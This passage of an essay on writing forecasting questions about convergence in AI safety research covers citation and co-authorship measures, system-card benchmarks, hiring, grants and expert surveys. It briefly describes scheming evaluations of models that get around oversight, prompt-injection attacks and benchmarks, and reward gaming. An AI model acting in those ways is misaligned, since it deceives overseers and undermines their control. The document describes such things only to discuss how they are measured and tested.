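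A question writer could add company reports and forum posts to the corpus, but then someone has to decide whether a 600-word post counts the same as a 40-page paper. For most purposes, it's better to include only proceedings and say so in the question's title.

### Citation shares

A forecaster could also count references and ask, "What fraction of the citations in next year's safety papers will go to interpretability papers?" This gives less weight to papers that nobody reads, but it needs several more resolution rules.

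A paper published in December has almost no citations by January, so the citation share for any year mostly reflects older work. The question writer could count only the citations a paper receives in its first two years, but then nobody could judge the papers from 2028 until the end of 2030.

Self-citation is another problem, since a large team with one agenda can raise that agenda's share of citations by citing its own papers. The usual remedy is to exclude citations between papers that share an author, though this misses colleagues who cite each other. Long reference lists also distort the share, because one survey with 300 references outweighs ten papers with 20 each. Giving each citing paper a total weight of one, divided equally among its references, fixes this.

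Even a carefully measured share of citations can miss convergence. Suppose interpretability papers and control papers each make 100 citations, and 90 of each 100 are to papers in the same area. Five years later, only 60 are. Interpretability receives half of the citations in both years, but citations between the two areas have risen from 10% to 40% of the total. That rise is much better evidence that the two groups are starting to use each other's work, so a question about shared standards should probably count citations between areas.

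Citations can also be used to define the agendas. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* uses a map that groups papers by their citations to find clusters with many papers relevant to robustness, interpretability or reward learning. This method can find relevant papers that use unexpected words, but the clusters depend on the algorithm, which ETO has been revising. A question tied to the old clusters would need an archived copy of them.

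### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure, 83.1%, comes from co-authorship. They argue that citations are a noisy sign of influence, whereas writing a paper together shows direct engagement. Their method went as follows:

1. They scored each of the 6,442 papers by dividing its safety keyword matches by its total matches. A score of 1 made it pure safety, 0 made it pure ethics, and the 9.5% in between were mixed.
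2. They scored authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers.
3. They dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, and linked those who had written together.
4. They calculated homophily, the fraction of links that join people in the same category. It came to 83.1%.
5. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times, and separately rewired the links at random, to see whether chance could produce such a high figure. It very rarely did.

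If two equally large and equally active groups formed links at random, about half of the links would stay within a group, so a within-group share of 83.1% looks like a deep divide.

When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both of their scores, which pushes them towards the same label. Taken literally, the definitions make it impossible for a pure safety author to have written with a pure ethics author, since their joint paper would need to have only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Any links between the safety and ethics groups must therefore depend on how the calculation treats mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out this bias towards shared labels, because it also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels.

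In the same study, Roytburg and Miller report a figure without this flaw. They linked papers that had authors in common and labeled each paper using only its own words. Homophily in that network was 71.2%, which still points to a real divide, but a shallower one. Other results are also less stark. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is just 15.0%, so ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

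A question about whether the two communities are merging could use the paper network and a threshold such as 60%. Its wording should make clear that it measures collaboration, because two groups can adopt the same methods by reading each other's work without coauthoring papers.

### Inferring consensus from citation networks

Measuring homophily requires labeling the groups first. Shwed and Bearman tried to do without labels in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) by examining how the citation network changed among papers on a disputed claim, such as whether smoking causes cancer.

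Their measure builds on modularity, which compares the links inside groups with the number you'd expect by chance. *Evolving network structure of academic institutions* has the standard formula, which can be written as

*Q* = (1/2*m*) × sum of (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*) over all pairs *i*, *j* in the same group.

Here *m* is the total number of links, *k*ᵢ is the number of links paper *i* has, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if papers *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise. For two equally well-connected groups, *Q* is the fraction of links inside groups minus one half, so it is 0.3 if 80% of links are internal and 0.1 if 60% are.

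The procedure is to divide the literature into periods, build a citation network for each one, use an algorithm to find the groups that maximize *Q*, and track how *Q* changes between periods. Shwed and Bearman found that as scientists reached consensus, internal divisions became less important to the network. They checked this on claims that were already settled, including that coffee does not cause cancer, and then applied the method to two disputes they treated as unresolved, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism.

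The vaccine case shows that the pattern over time needs interpretation. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) claims that research in this case followed a flat path because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. Smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to old questions, while climate research kept turning recent answers into new questions.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats a lack of citations as disagreement and doesn't distinguish approving citations from critical ones. Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood what the groups were for. They also said that sorting citations into positive and negative would need expert judgment, which the method was designed to avoid.

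I find the objection more worrying for AI safety than for smoking. All the smoking papers addressed one claim, so a split between them could plausibly reflect a dispute. Interpretability and control researchers may ignore each other's papers just because they work on different problems. The method would suit a narrow claim better, for instance that a model's written reasoning reliably shows how it reached its answer.

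*Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) extends the idea to new research areas and interprets falling modularity as a sign of integration. But in its data, larger networks also tended to have lower modularity, so growth may have caused part of the decline. Since AI safety is growing fast, a question about modularity should use equal-sized samples from each period.

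Changes in publishing can also affect the number, and a forecaster who knows the research field well might well miss them. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracked two HIV/AIDS journals in four-year windows, linking papers that cited the same sources. Modularity generally rose from 1988 to 2008, but dropped sharply in both journals after they began putting discipline-like labels on their articles.

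### A drafted question

A paper share is the easiest of these measures to resolve. The draft question below covers only the main machine-learning conferences. Interpretability papers made up 28.2% of the safety papers in the conference-paper tracker across all years. The threshold is 40%, because at 30% a few classification errors could decide the answer.

*Will interpretability account for at least 40% of AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2028?*

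- Dates: Forecasting opens on 15 January 2027 and closes on 31 December 2027. The question resolves by 31 March 2029.
- Corpus: All main-conference papers on the three conferences' official lists for 2028, as they stand on 31 January 2029. Workshop papers do not count. If one list is missing, the other two decide. If two are missing, the resolver annuls the question.
- Match: DeepSeek V4 Flash reads each title and abstract, one paper per request, using the tracker's published prompts as they stood on the opening day. A paper counts as safety if the model puts it in the AI safety class, and as interpretability if the model then assigns it to that subdomain.
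- Calculation: Divide the interpretability papers by all the safety papers, without rounding. Exactly 40% resolves Yes. With fewer than 500 safety papers, the resolver annuls the question.
- Baseline: Before opening, the creator runs the same procedure on all three conferences for 2026 and posts the share, the labels and the model's version and settings.
- Replacement model: If that version is no longer available, the creator uses the newest DeepSeek model that gives the same subdomain as the archived labels for at least 90% of 500 randomly chosen safety papers from 2026. If no model passes, the resolver annuls the question.
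- Resolver: The creator runs the count and posts the code, the list of papers and every label by 28 February 2029. Anyone may report a mistake in running the procedure until 14 March. Disagreeing with the model about a paper does not count as a mistake.

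## Questions resolved from what laboratories and funders do: benchmarks, hiring and grants

AI companies do much of their safety work without writing papers, and funders influence what researchers do years before any papers appear. So a question about convergence could also resolve from documents these organisations publish, such as safety reports on new models, job adverts, team pages and lists of grants. Safety reports are most useful for questions about shared standards, while hiring and grant records are most useful for questions about where the field's effort goes. Each organisation decides what to publish and what to call it, though, so these records can change when the research hasn't.

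### What counts as adopting a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare models. "Adopting" one could mean at least three things:

- A developer reports a result in a system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. This is the best evidence of what a company thinks it should test before a release.
- Researchers use the benchmark in a paper. A simple count would include papers that run a benchmark only to show that it is flawed.
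- A regulator requires it. Every company might then adopt it in the same month, including those that think it is a bad test.

Koch and colleagues have already counted dataset use in machine learning papers. They found in 2021 that researchers working on the same task were increasingly using the same few datasets. Many of these datasets came from other tasks, and a few elite institutions had introduced most of the popular ones. A shared dataset makes results comparable, but a researcher might choose it just because reviewers expect to see it. For AI safety, system cards are probably a better source than papers, since the companies that write them also decide whether to release the models.

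### What the system cards share

The table compares how three developers describe four areas of risk. Anthropic's column comes from its 1 September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's column comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), except for the entry on AI research, which comes from a company statement to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Google's column comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so it is about ten months older than the others.

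| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Its most capable models so far | Model reaches the "Critical" threshold | One of four main risk domains |
| Biology | Same safeguards as for the previous model | Tests of resistance to misuse include biological risks | Shares a domain with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks |
| AI doing AI research | Risk still low | A research leader covers "AI self-improvement" | One of four main risk domains |
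| Misalignment | Risk raised from very low to low | New suite of alignment tests | An exploratory approach |

The three companies largely agree on which risks to worry about. That agreement is a weak shared standard, because two companies can both assess cyber risk with tests that have nothing in common.

Comparisons from 2025 suggest that this was happening. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what each developer disclosed about its tests. For scheming, where a model secretly works against its overseers, one entry describes evaluations by an outside organisation, Apollo Research. Another describes five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and seven of whether it can reason about its own situation. A later edition shows a similar difference for cyberattacks. One developer used eight challenges covering four skills, such as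 reconnaissance and tool development, and another described threat-modelling exercises.

The closest thing to a shared test in the 2026 cards is for prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will follow them. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks, and reports results from its "IPI Arena". In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Two of the three developers share a test if these are the same benchmark, but only a supplier if they aren't. So that a resolver can tell, the criteria should identify a benchmark by its published tasks or version number as well as its name.

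The documents can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026. It corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, because of a misconfiguration, and added results on updated versions of some alignment tests. Anthropic first corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release. Questions resolved from these cards need a rule about which version counts, for instance a copy saved 30 days after publication.

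Labs sometimes release a model before its model card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although a spokesperson had already promised that it was "forthcoming". *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* points out that Google DeepMind also divides its safety claims about Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a safety report and a methodology supplement. If a question counted only "system cards", its resolver might conclude that Google had skipped a test when it had reported the result in another document.

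### Adoption can change when opinions don't

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly every item right, so their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", from its system cards for this reason. A forecaster who had bet on either test becoming a standard would have lost, even though OpenAI was still testing for prompt injection, with harder attacks. On its current test of hidden instructions, the rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in one model generation, so OpenAI may soon drop that test too.

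A developer can also replace a test while reporting on the same subject. OpenAI introduced its "Production Benchmarks" after its earlier "Standard" evaluations became relatively saturated. It warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Two cards could therefore use the same name for quite different tests.

Unlike saturation, a legal requirement to use a test would suddenly raise its adoption. Metaculus forecasters give a 34% chance that somebody will mandate AI safety checks before 20 January 2029, according to a list beside the question *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*. If the mandate names a test, a question about voluntary adoption could resolve Yes because labs had to comply. The question should either exclude legally required tests or say in its title that they count.

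The best way to guard against saturation is to ask about *any* shared test in a category. If the question names a single benchmark, forecasters have to predict both whether companies will agree on it and how long it will stay difficult.

Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) asked a similar question about 17 companies, with a deadline of 2026. An early forecast gave Google DeepMind 50%, Microsoft 25% and Meta 14%, and by October 2025 the Metaculus figure for Google DeepMind had dropped to 20%. Those numbers are strange if you read only the title, because Google DeepMind had had a framework for assessing severe risks since May 2024. The criteria presumably required more than in-house testing, so quoting the 20% without them would give a very misleading picture of the industry.

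Questions about "every" or "any" company create another problem, because the answer can depend on the single least cooperative company. Forecasters gave an 11% chance that *every* frontier lab would be collaborating with another on safety research on 1 January 2030, and a 75% chance that *some* frontier model would come out in 2029 without third-party evaluations. A question about convergence should usually ask about a share of named companies, or about a fixed group that doesn't grow when a new competitor appears.

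### A drafted benchmark question

This draft uses three companies because they publish enough for a resolver to compare them. It specifies three shared tests because one could easily be a coincidence.

*Will Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all report results on at least three of the same outside safety evaluations in 2028?*

- Dates: Forecasting opens on 15 January 2027 and closes on 31 December 2027. The question resolves by 31 March 2029.
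- Documents: For every general-purpose model that a company releases to the public in 2028, the system card, model card and safety report count, along with any appendix or supplement they link to. The creator saves each document 30 days after its publication and ignores later changes. A document that appears after 31 December 2028 does not count.
- Safety evaluation: The test must measure dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse or attack, or misaligned behaviour. An organisation independent of all three companies must have written most of its tasks.
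- Same evaluation: The documents must identify the same benchmark by name or by a link to its tasks. Numbered versions of one benchmark count as the same evaluation. Two different tests from one supplier do not.
- Reported: Each company must give a numerical result for at least one of its own models. The three results need not appear on the same day or concern models of similar ability.
- Legal duties: An evaluation does not count if a law or regulator required any of the three companies to run that particular test. A general duty to assess risks does not exclude it.
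- Missing documents: If a company releases a model but publishes no qualifying document, the question resolves No. If a company releases no general-purpose model in 2028, or merges with another of the three, the resolver annuls the question.
- Baseline: Before opening, the creator applies the same rules to documents from 2026 and posts the list of shared evaluations. If there are already three or more, the threshold becomes the 2026 number plus two.
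- Resolver: The creator posts a table with the passage that supports each entry by 28 February 2029. Anyone may point out a missed or mistaken entry until 14 March.

The rule about missing documents is debatable, since the question would resolve No even if a company ran all three tests but published nothing. No still seems the better answer here, because outsiders can't check a standard that companies apply in secret.

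### Counting research practices

Researchers can share standards of evidence even when they run different tests. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, suggests a way to measure this by reading a sample of alignment papers and marking yes or no for each of five observable practices in each paper.

Navaie registered a plan to code at least 30 randomly chosen papers, with two people coding each one. The published results come from a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone. Four were about RLHF, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness.

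| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0% to 27.8% |
| States residual risk or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% |

The first row is the most useful for thinking about convergence. In this tiny sample, all four papers on red-teaming or robustness reported worst-case results, and none of the six on RLHF or interpretability did. The overall rate was 40%, but it could rise to 60% just because red-teaming grew, without any other area adopting the practice. It would be better to ask whether each area had reached a threshold, or whether the gap between the highest and lowest areas had shrunk.

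Navaie emphasizes the zero for independent verification more, and argues that even the upper end of the interval shows the practice can't be common. This seems too strong, because a paper counted only if it cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its own central claim, and most papers come out before anyone has had time to replicate them. Other fields might score close to zero on this measure too. A resolver could fix the problem by checking two years later whether anyone had tried to replicate the paper.

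The measure for uncertainty is easy to pass because it requires only a substantive discussion of limitations. Navaie also scored eight alignment papers on a stricter scale, whose criteria included a structured register of uncertainties and a numerical statement of the remaining risk. Papers in every area scored close to zero on this scale. Someone asking whether the field has a shared standard for reporting uncertainty could find that almost everyone meets it or that almost no one does, depending on which of the two definitions they used.

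The full study will still be small for forecasting. If 12 papers out of 30 showed a practice, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 58%. With 80 out of 200, it would run from about 33% to 47%. A question with a threshold of 50% would need the larger sample to be very useful. The resolver would also need two coders and would have to check their agreement in advance. Coding a few hundred papers by hand is a lot of work for one question, though a language model could do a first pass.

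### What hiring data can show

If companies are settling on one agenda, their hiring should eventually reflect it. There are three obvious places to look.

| Source | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | The posts a company currently wants to fill | Posts it fills without advertising, internal transfers, and adverts that cover several hires |
| Team pages | Teams and people a company chooses to list | Work that continues under another team's name, and staff who aren't on the page |
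| Stated headcounts | Staff who meet somebody's definition of "safety" | People who divide their time between safety and products |

Published headcounts differ enormously, though they seem the most direct measure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 15 full-time technical safety staff at OpenAI. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) gives what it calls a rough estimate for the leading companies. *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI.

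The two counts of OpenAI's safety staff probably measure different things. OpenAI may well have hired safety staff between the counts, but probably not enough to explain a thirteenfold difference. The growth analysis includes teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. According to the commentary, Olson's count doesn't define "safety", even though alignment research, red-teaming, trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs.

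*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* based its estimates on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and each organisation's published work, followed by what its author calls an "intuitive guess". One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the dataset. Another noticed that revisions kept raising the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. On another copy of the post, a member of a Cambridge institute wrote that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did work specifically relevant to governing transformative AI.

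The dataset also gives each organisation only one agenda, so measures of convergence can depend heavily on how a large organisation is labelled. It classifies all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, which gives interpretability 122 of the field's 604 technical staff and "LLM safety" (safety work on large language models) 82. Classifying Anthropic under LLM safety would also be defensible, and it would swap the two totals, reducing interpretability's share from 20% to 14% even if nobody changed jobs. Nearly a third of the staff belong to organisations under "Misc technical AI safety research", a category that could hide almost any trend.

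Questions based on team pages don't require guessing at numbers, but they depend on what companies call their teams. Arb Research's 2025 list of OpenAI's safety teams included Alignment, Safety Systems and Preparedness. Safety Systems contained teams for interpretability, robustness and safety oversight. A forecaster could ask how many leading companies have an interpretability team. But companies reorganise often, which can make such a question hard to resolve, as the events at OpenAI in summer 2026 show.

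*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under one vice president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month. OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded the team. Yet the Financial Times and OpenAI described much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that its research leaders in these areas all answered to the head of safety.

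Suppose a question had asked whether OpenAI would have a Preparedness team on 1 August 2026. One resolver could answer Yes because the company said it had one, and another could answer No because no single team covered all the risks any more, even though they agreed on nearly every fact. The question would have needed a functional definition, such as at least five people who work mainly on catastrophic risk and report to the same manager. But outsiders could rarely check that, so the clearer question might be impossible to resolve.

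### Forecasts about safety teams

Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* asked about 2026, 2030 and 2036. The forecasts changed as follows.

| When | 2026 | 2030 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| September 2025 | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| After the 2026 part resolved | Resolved Yes | 28% | 20% |

The 41 forecasters in the last row seem to expect safety teams to become nearly universal among leading labs, which would be convergence of a sort. But one lab is enough to resolve the question Yes, so the definition of "leading" matters as much as the definition of "safety team". If "leading" included any company whose largest training run was within a factor of 100 of the record, a newcomer could settle the question even if all the established companies kept their teams. Including Chinese AI companies could also decide the answer, because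 Arb Research says they don't attempt to be safe and often don't use even ordinary safeguards.

Asking about each company separately gives more information. On Metaculus, *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) covered three companies, with a deadline of 1 January 2025. It resolved three weeks after the deadline, with Yes for OpenAI and No for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A single question about whether "leading labs" would create such committees would have lost that difference. However, only 21 people made forecasts, and the question concerns corporate governance rather than research methods.

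For research agendas, job postings may be the most practical source. A question writer could name five companies, save their careers pages on the first working day of each month, and count each job reference number once. The writer might then ask what share of the year's safety posts mention interpretability in the title or list of duties. Because this measures planned growth, an agenda with a large and stable team could seem to be disappearing. Companies can also inflate the count by accident, since one that advertises the same job under a new number every month will add twelve posts.

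### Calculating grant shares

Grants have some advantages over job adverts, since funders often publish the amount, date, recipient and purpose. Two natural sources are the grants database of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the awards of the Alignment Project, a research funding programme of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The calculation has four steps:

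1. Save every award with a date inside the window.
2. Keep the awards for technical AI safety research.
3. Assign each award to an agenda. If it covers several, divide the amount equally among them.
4. Add up the money for each agenda and divide by the total.

The results are shares that sum to 1, so they can go directly into the concentration index. But choices about how to count grants can change the shares a lot. A three-year grant of $3 million could count as $3 million in the year of the award or as $1 million in each of three years. The first method is easier to check but makes annual shares fluctuate more. Some grants go to intermediaries that award the money again, and including both payments would count the same money twice. General support for an organisation may not be tied to any agenda.

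Funders' own categories won't solve these problems. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes one of the Alignment Project's research areas, the study of how training determines the way a model generalises. The same area includes sections on scalable oversight and adversarial robustness, which the tracker of conference papers treats as separate subdomains. A grant to study debate between AI systems could therefore count as learning theory under the funder's categories and scalable oversight under the tracker's. Someone comparing grant shares with paper shares would have to reclassify all the grants.

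Grant databases also leave out what companies spend on their own research. For example, Arb Research describes iterative alignment as "funded by most of the industry". If companies moved half of their interpretability researchers to iterative alignment, the grant shares might not change. The title of a question based on grants should therefore specify that it concerns outside funding.

### When one funder dominates

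Suppose one funder provides a fraction *w* of all the grant money. If it gives an agenda a share *B* of its own budget, and the other funders together give that agenda a share *R* of theirs, the agenda's overall share is

*S* = *wB* + (1 − *w*)*R*.

Suppose one funder provides 80% of a field's money, and every funder spends 25% of its budget on interpretability. If the large funder raises its share to 50% and the others don't change, interpretability's share of all funding rises from 25% to 45%. If all the others raise their shares to 50% and the large funder doesn't change, the overall share rises only to 30%. If the others were twenty small funders that had each reached the same conclusion independently, their change would be much better evidence of growing agreement, but the measure would move only a quarter as far.

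This doesn't make the 45% figure wrong. If the question is where grant money goes, one funder's decision really does change the answer. It will also change what researchers do, since people who need money will write proposals that fit the new priorities. The mistake would be to treat the figure as a sign that the field had been persuaded of something. A few members of staff at one organisation may have been persuaded, and they could just as easily change their minds the next year. (They would also know the outcome before other forecasters.)

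Funders are not always independent of each other or of the people who study the field. Arb Research lists both Coefficient Giving and the UK AISI among the funders of work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's review. This is not improper, but if the review influenced the categories and the funder influenced the grants, the two sources would be poor checks on each other.

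A question writer can calculate the shares with and without the largest funder and publish both. Another option is to weight funders equally regardless of budget, though a foundation with three small grants could then count as much as a government. The writer can also require two funders to agree, so that neither one's decision settles the question alone. The draft below does this and sets a minimum number of awards so that a few grants can't decide the outcome.

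### A drafted funding question

*Will the same research agenda receive at least 30% of technical AI safety grant money from both Coefficient Giving and the UK AISI's Alignment Project in 2028 and 2029?*

- Dates: Forecasting opens on 15 January 2027 and closes on 31 December 2027. The question covers awards dated from 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2029, because funding rounds may not happen every year. It resolves by 30 June 2030.
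- Sources: The resolver uses Coefficient Giving's public grants database and the Alignment Project's public list of awards, as they stand on 31 March 2030. If a funder changes its name, its successor counts. The creator saves copies of both sources every three months.
- Included awards: The published description must identify technical research intended to make AI systems safer. Awards for policy, advocacy, conferences or general career support do not count.
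- Agendas: The categories are the 17 safety subdomains in the conference-paper tracker, with the definitions published on the opening day. Two people who receive no money from either funder classify each award without seeing the other's answers, and a third decides where they differ. An award that covers several subdomains counts equally towards each.
- Amounts: The full amount counts on the award date. Each funder's shares use the currency in which it reports, so no conversion is necessary. Awards with no published amount do not count.
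- Joint awards: If the two funders support a project together, each one's contribution counts in its own total. If the contributions are not public, the award does not count for either.
- Unclear awards: General support with no identifiable subdomain stays out of the calculation. If such awards make up more than half of either funder's technical safety money, the resolver annuls the question.
- Minimum: Each funder must have at least 20 classified awards. Otherwise the resolver annuls the question.
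- Calculation: For each funder, divide the money for each subdomain by all the money the resolver has classified. The question resolves Yes if at least one subdomain reaches 30%, without rounding, at both funders.
- Baseline: Before opening, the creator runs the same calculation on awards from 2025 and 2026 and posts every label. If one subdomain already reaches 30% at both funders, the threshold rises to ten percentage points above the lower of its two shares.
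- Resolver: The creator posts the awards, labels and calculation by 31 May 2030. Anyone may report a missing award or an arithmetical error until 14 June, but the classifiers' decisions are final.

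## Questions resolved by asking researchers

If a question is about researchers' shared beliefs, its resolver has to ask them. Grants and job adverts show which agendas get the most effort, but people often work on an agenda because an employer or funder pays for it, and might privately think a different one is more promising. The result of asking depends on who is asked, how many of them reply and how they interpret the wording.

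### Shah's question about safety concerns

In July 2020, the research organisation Ought ran a forecasting competition on LessWrong, using a question from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah: "When will a majority of AGI researchers agree with safety concerns?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Shah thought that companies and governments would accept the drawbacks of safer methods only if prestigious AI researchers believed the risks were real.

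To define "agree", Shah imagined talking every year to the 1,000 AI researchers in industry with the highest salaries and the 1,000 in academia with the most citations. After each conversation he would answer three questions, yes or no:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI? (Work on AGI safety counts.)
2. Does the person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does the person agree that at least one concern is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

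He would then divide the number of people with three yeses by the number with a yes to the first question. The answer is the year when this fraction reaches 0.5, or "after 2100" if it never does.

Nobody was going to hold 2,000 interviews a year, so the entrants competed to predict what Shah would forecast after reading their comments. The comments are still a good record of how people misread a carefully written survey question.

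One commenter went through the 20 most-cited AI researchers and guessed that about nine would qualify and that seven of those nine would pass the third test. They gave a 65% chance that the fraction would reach 0.5 within a couple of years. But they had misread the denominator as everyone who passed the first two tests. Suppose 100 people work on AGI, 30 of them understand the concerns, and 21 of those 30 agree. Shah's fraction is 21 out of 100, or 21%, while the commenter's is 21 out of 30, or 70%. After noticing the mistake, the commenter put the current figure at about a third.

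Others disagreed about who counted as an AGI researcher. One expected the label to exclude most mainstream AI researchers, which would raise the fraction. Another argued that language model research was also relevant to AGI, and that hardly anyone in that field understood the concerns. This commenter recognised one person who was probably sympathetic in a list of the 100 most-cited researchers in natural language processing. Shah agreed with the broader definition.

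Even the word "build" was ambiguous. If building superintelligent AGI includes early theoretical work, almost everyone working on AGI would have to admit to being irresponsible to pass the third test. If it means finishing the last training run of a working system, well over half might have agreed already. Shah replied that he meant something closer to the final training run, but a resolver who included early theoretical work could have got nearly the opposite result from the same 2,000 people.

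Shah spent about 30 minutes on his first forecast. He gave a 0.1% chance that a majority already agreed and a 35% chance that this would happen after 2100 or never. After the comments, he raised these to 3% and 40%, and said that 0.1% had been "way too confident". That figure was about opinion in 2020, and he could have learned more about it from even a small survey than from 30 minutes of thought.

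### Asking about methods instead

A survey meant to show whether researchers agree on *methods* has to list the methods and count the support for each. Replacing "concern" with "method" in Shah's third test wouldn't be enough, because that test only requires each person to accept at least one concern. Sixty people out of 100 could pass it even if no single concern had more than ten supporters. Similarly, 90% of safety researchers might say that at least one current method is promising while all thinking of different ones.

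For a question about methods, it also makes more sense to survey people who do safety research. A highly paid expert on image generation may have no view on whether interpretability is more useful than control.

Shah's second test has a subtler problem, because "the main concerns of the safety community" can change. In 2020 he would have looked for an understanding of three things:

- Reward gaming, where an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.
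- Instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as gaining resources.
- The difficulty of getting a machine to learn what people value.

Shah would not have required knowledge of inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model ends up pursuing the goal it was trained on, because the safety community "hasn't converged" on its importance. If the community had later converged, the test would have become harder, and Shah's fraction could have fallen because safety researchers agreed *more*. A fixed list of ideas avoids this problem. Field's *A Survey of AI Experts* (2025) came fairly close to running the second test by asking 111 experts how familiar they were with safety concepts and what objections they had to AI safety. A survey on methods could likewise check that respondents know what each agenda is before asking them to compare agendas.

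The format of the answers matters as well. A survey could ask everyone to pick one agenda, or to divide 100 points of research effort among several. Points give more detail, but their average can hide total disagreement. Suppose one researcher gives all 100 points to interpretability and another gives all 100 to control. The average is 50 each. If both researchers had split their points 50–50, the average would be the same, although they would agree completely. To measure agreement, compare people in pairs. If two people give agenda *i* the shares *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, their overlap is

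*O* = sum over all agendas of min(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ).

The overlap is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The average overlap across all pairs of respondents measures how much they share priorities, which the concentration index of the average answer does not.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that Arb Research wrote for Open Philanthropy, includes an early question about methods. It describes an imagined 2040 poll that asks experts whether progress came from "philosophy style" or "engineering style" alignment research. Forecasters predict the share of experts who would choose each. Arb Research suggests picking the experts by their karma on the Alignment Forum (the votes their posts have received) and tells forecasters to assume that everyone replies. Karma is easy to look up, but using it favors people who write forum posts, and they may well prefer the philosophy style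 more than engineers who don't post do.

### Will experts call alignment techniques sufficient?

The Metaculus question *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029…* (2025) asks how many of those experts will call the alignment techniques of the day "sufficient". It opened on 23 January 2025, closes on 1 January 2030 and should resolve two weeks later.

The Metaculus question probably grew out of Arb Research's list, since Metaculus built its Future of AI series on those questions. The closest question on that list asks whether at least 85% of alignment researchers will consider alignment solved by 2028, 2033, 2037 or 2042. The Metaculus question improves on it by asking for a percentage, because 10% and 84% would both count as No on the older version.

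The forecasts have varied widely. The median was 23.6% with 14 forecasters, 29.8% with 25 and 30.6% with 33. Metaculus showed 40.6% in September 2025, but by June 2026 the figure had fallen to 19.8% with 37 forecasters, according to a list beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. These swings are hard to interpret because forecasters have to predict who will run a survey and whom they will treat as an expert, as well as what the experts will think. Question writers also need to specify what "sufficient" techniques must be sufficient for, since the same person could think today's techniques are good enough for today's chatbots but hopeless for superintelligence.

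Experts who become convinced that current techniques suffice may also leave the field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. A survey of people employed in alignment in 2029 could easily miss him. If 60 of a field's 200 researchers think current techniques suffice, and half of those 60 leave, the share who think so drops from 30% to about 18%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Continuing to survey people who were in the field at the start, whatever they do now, avoids this problem.

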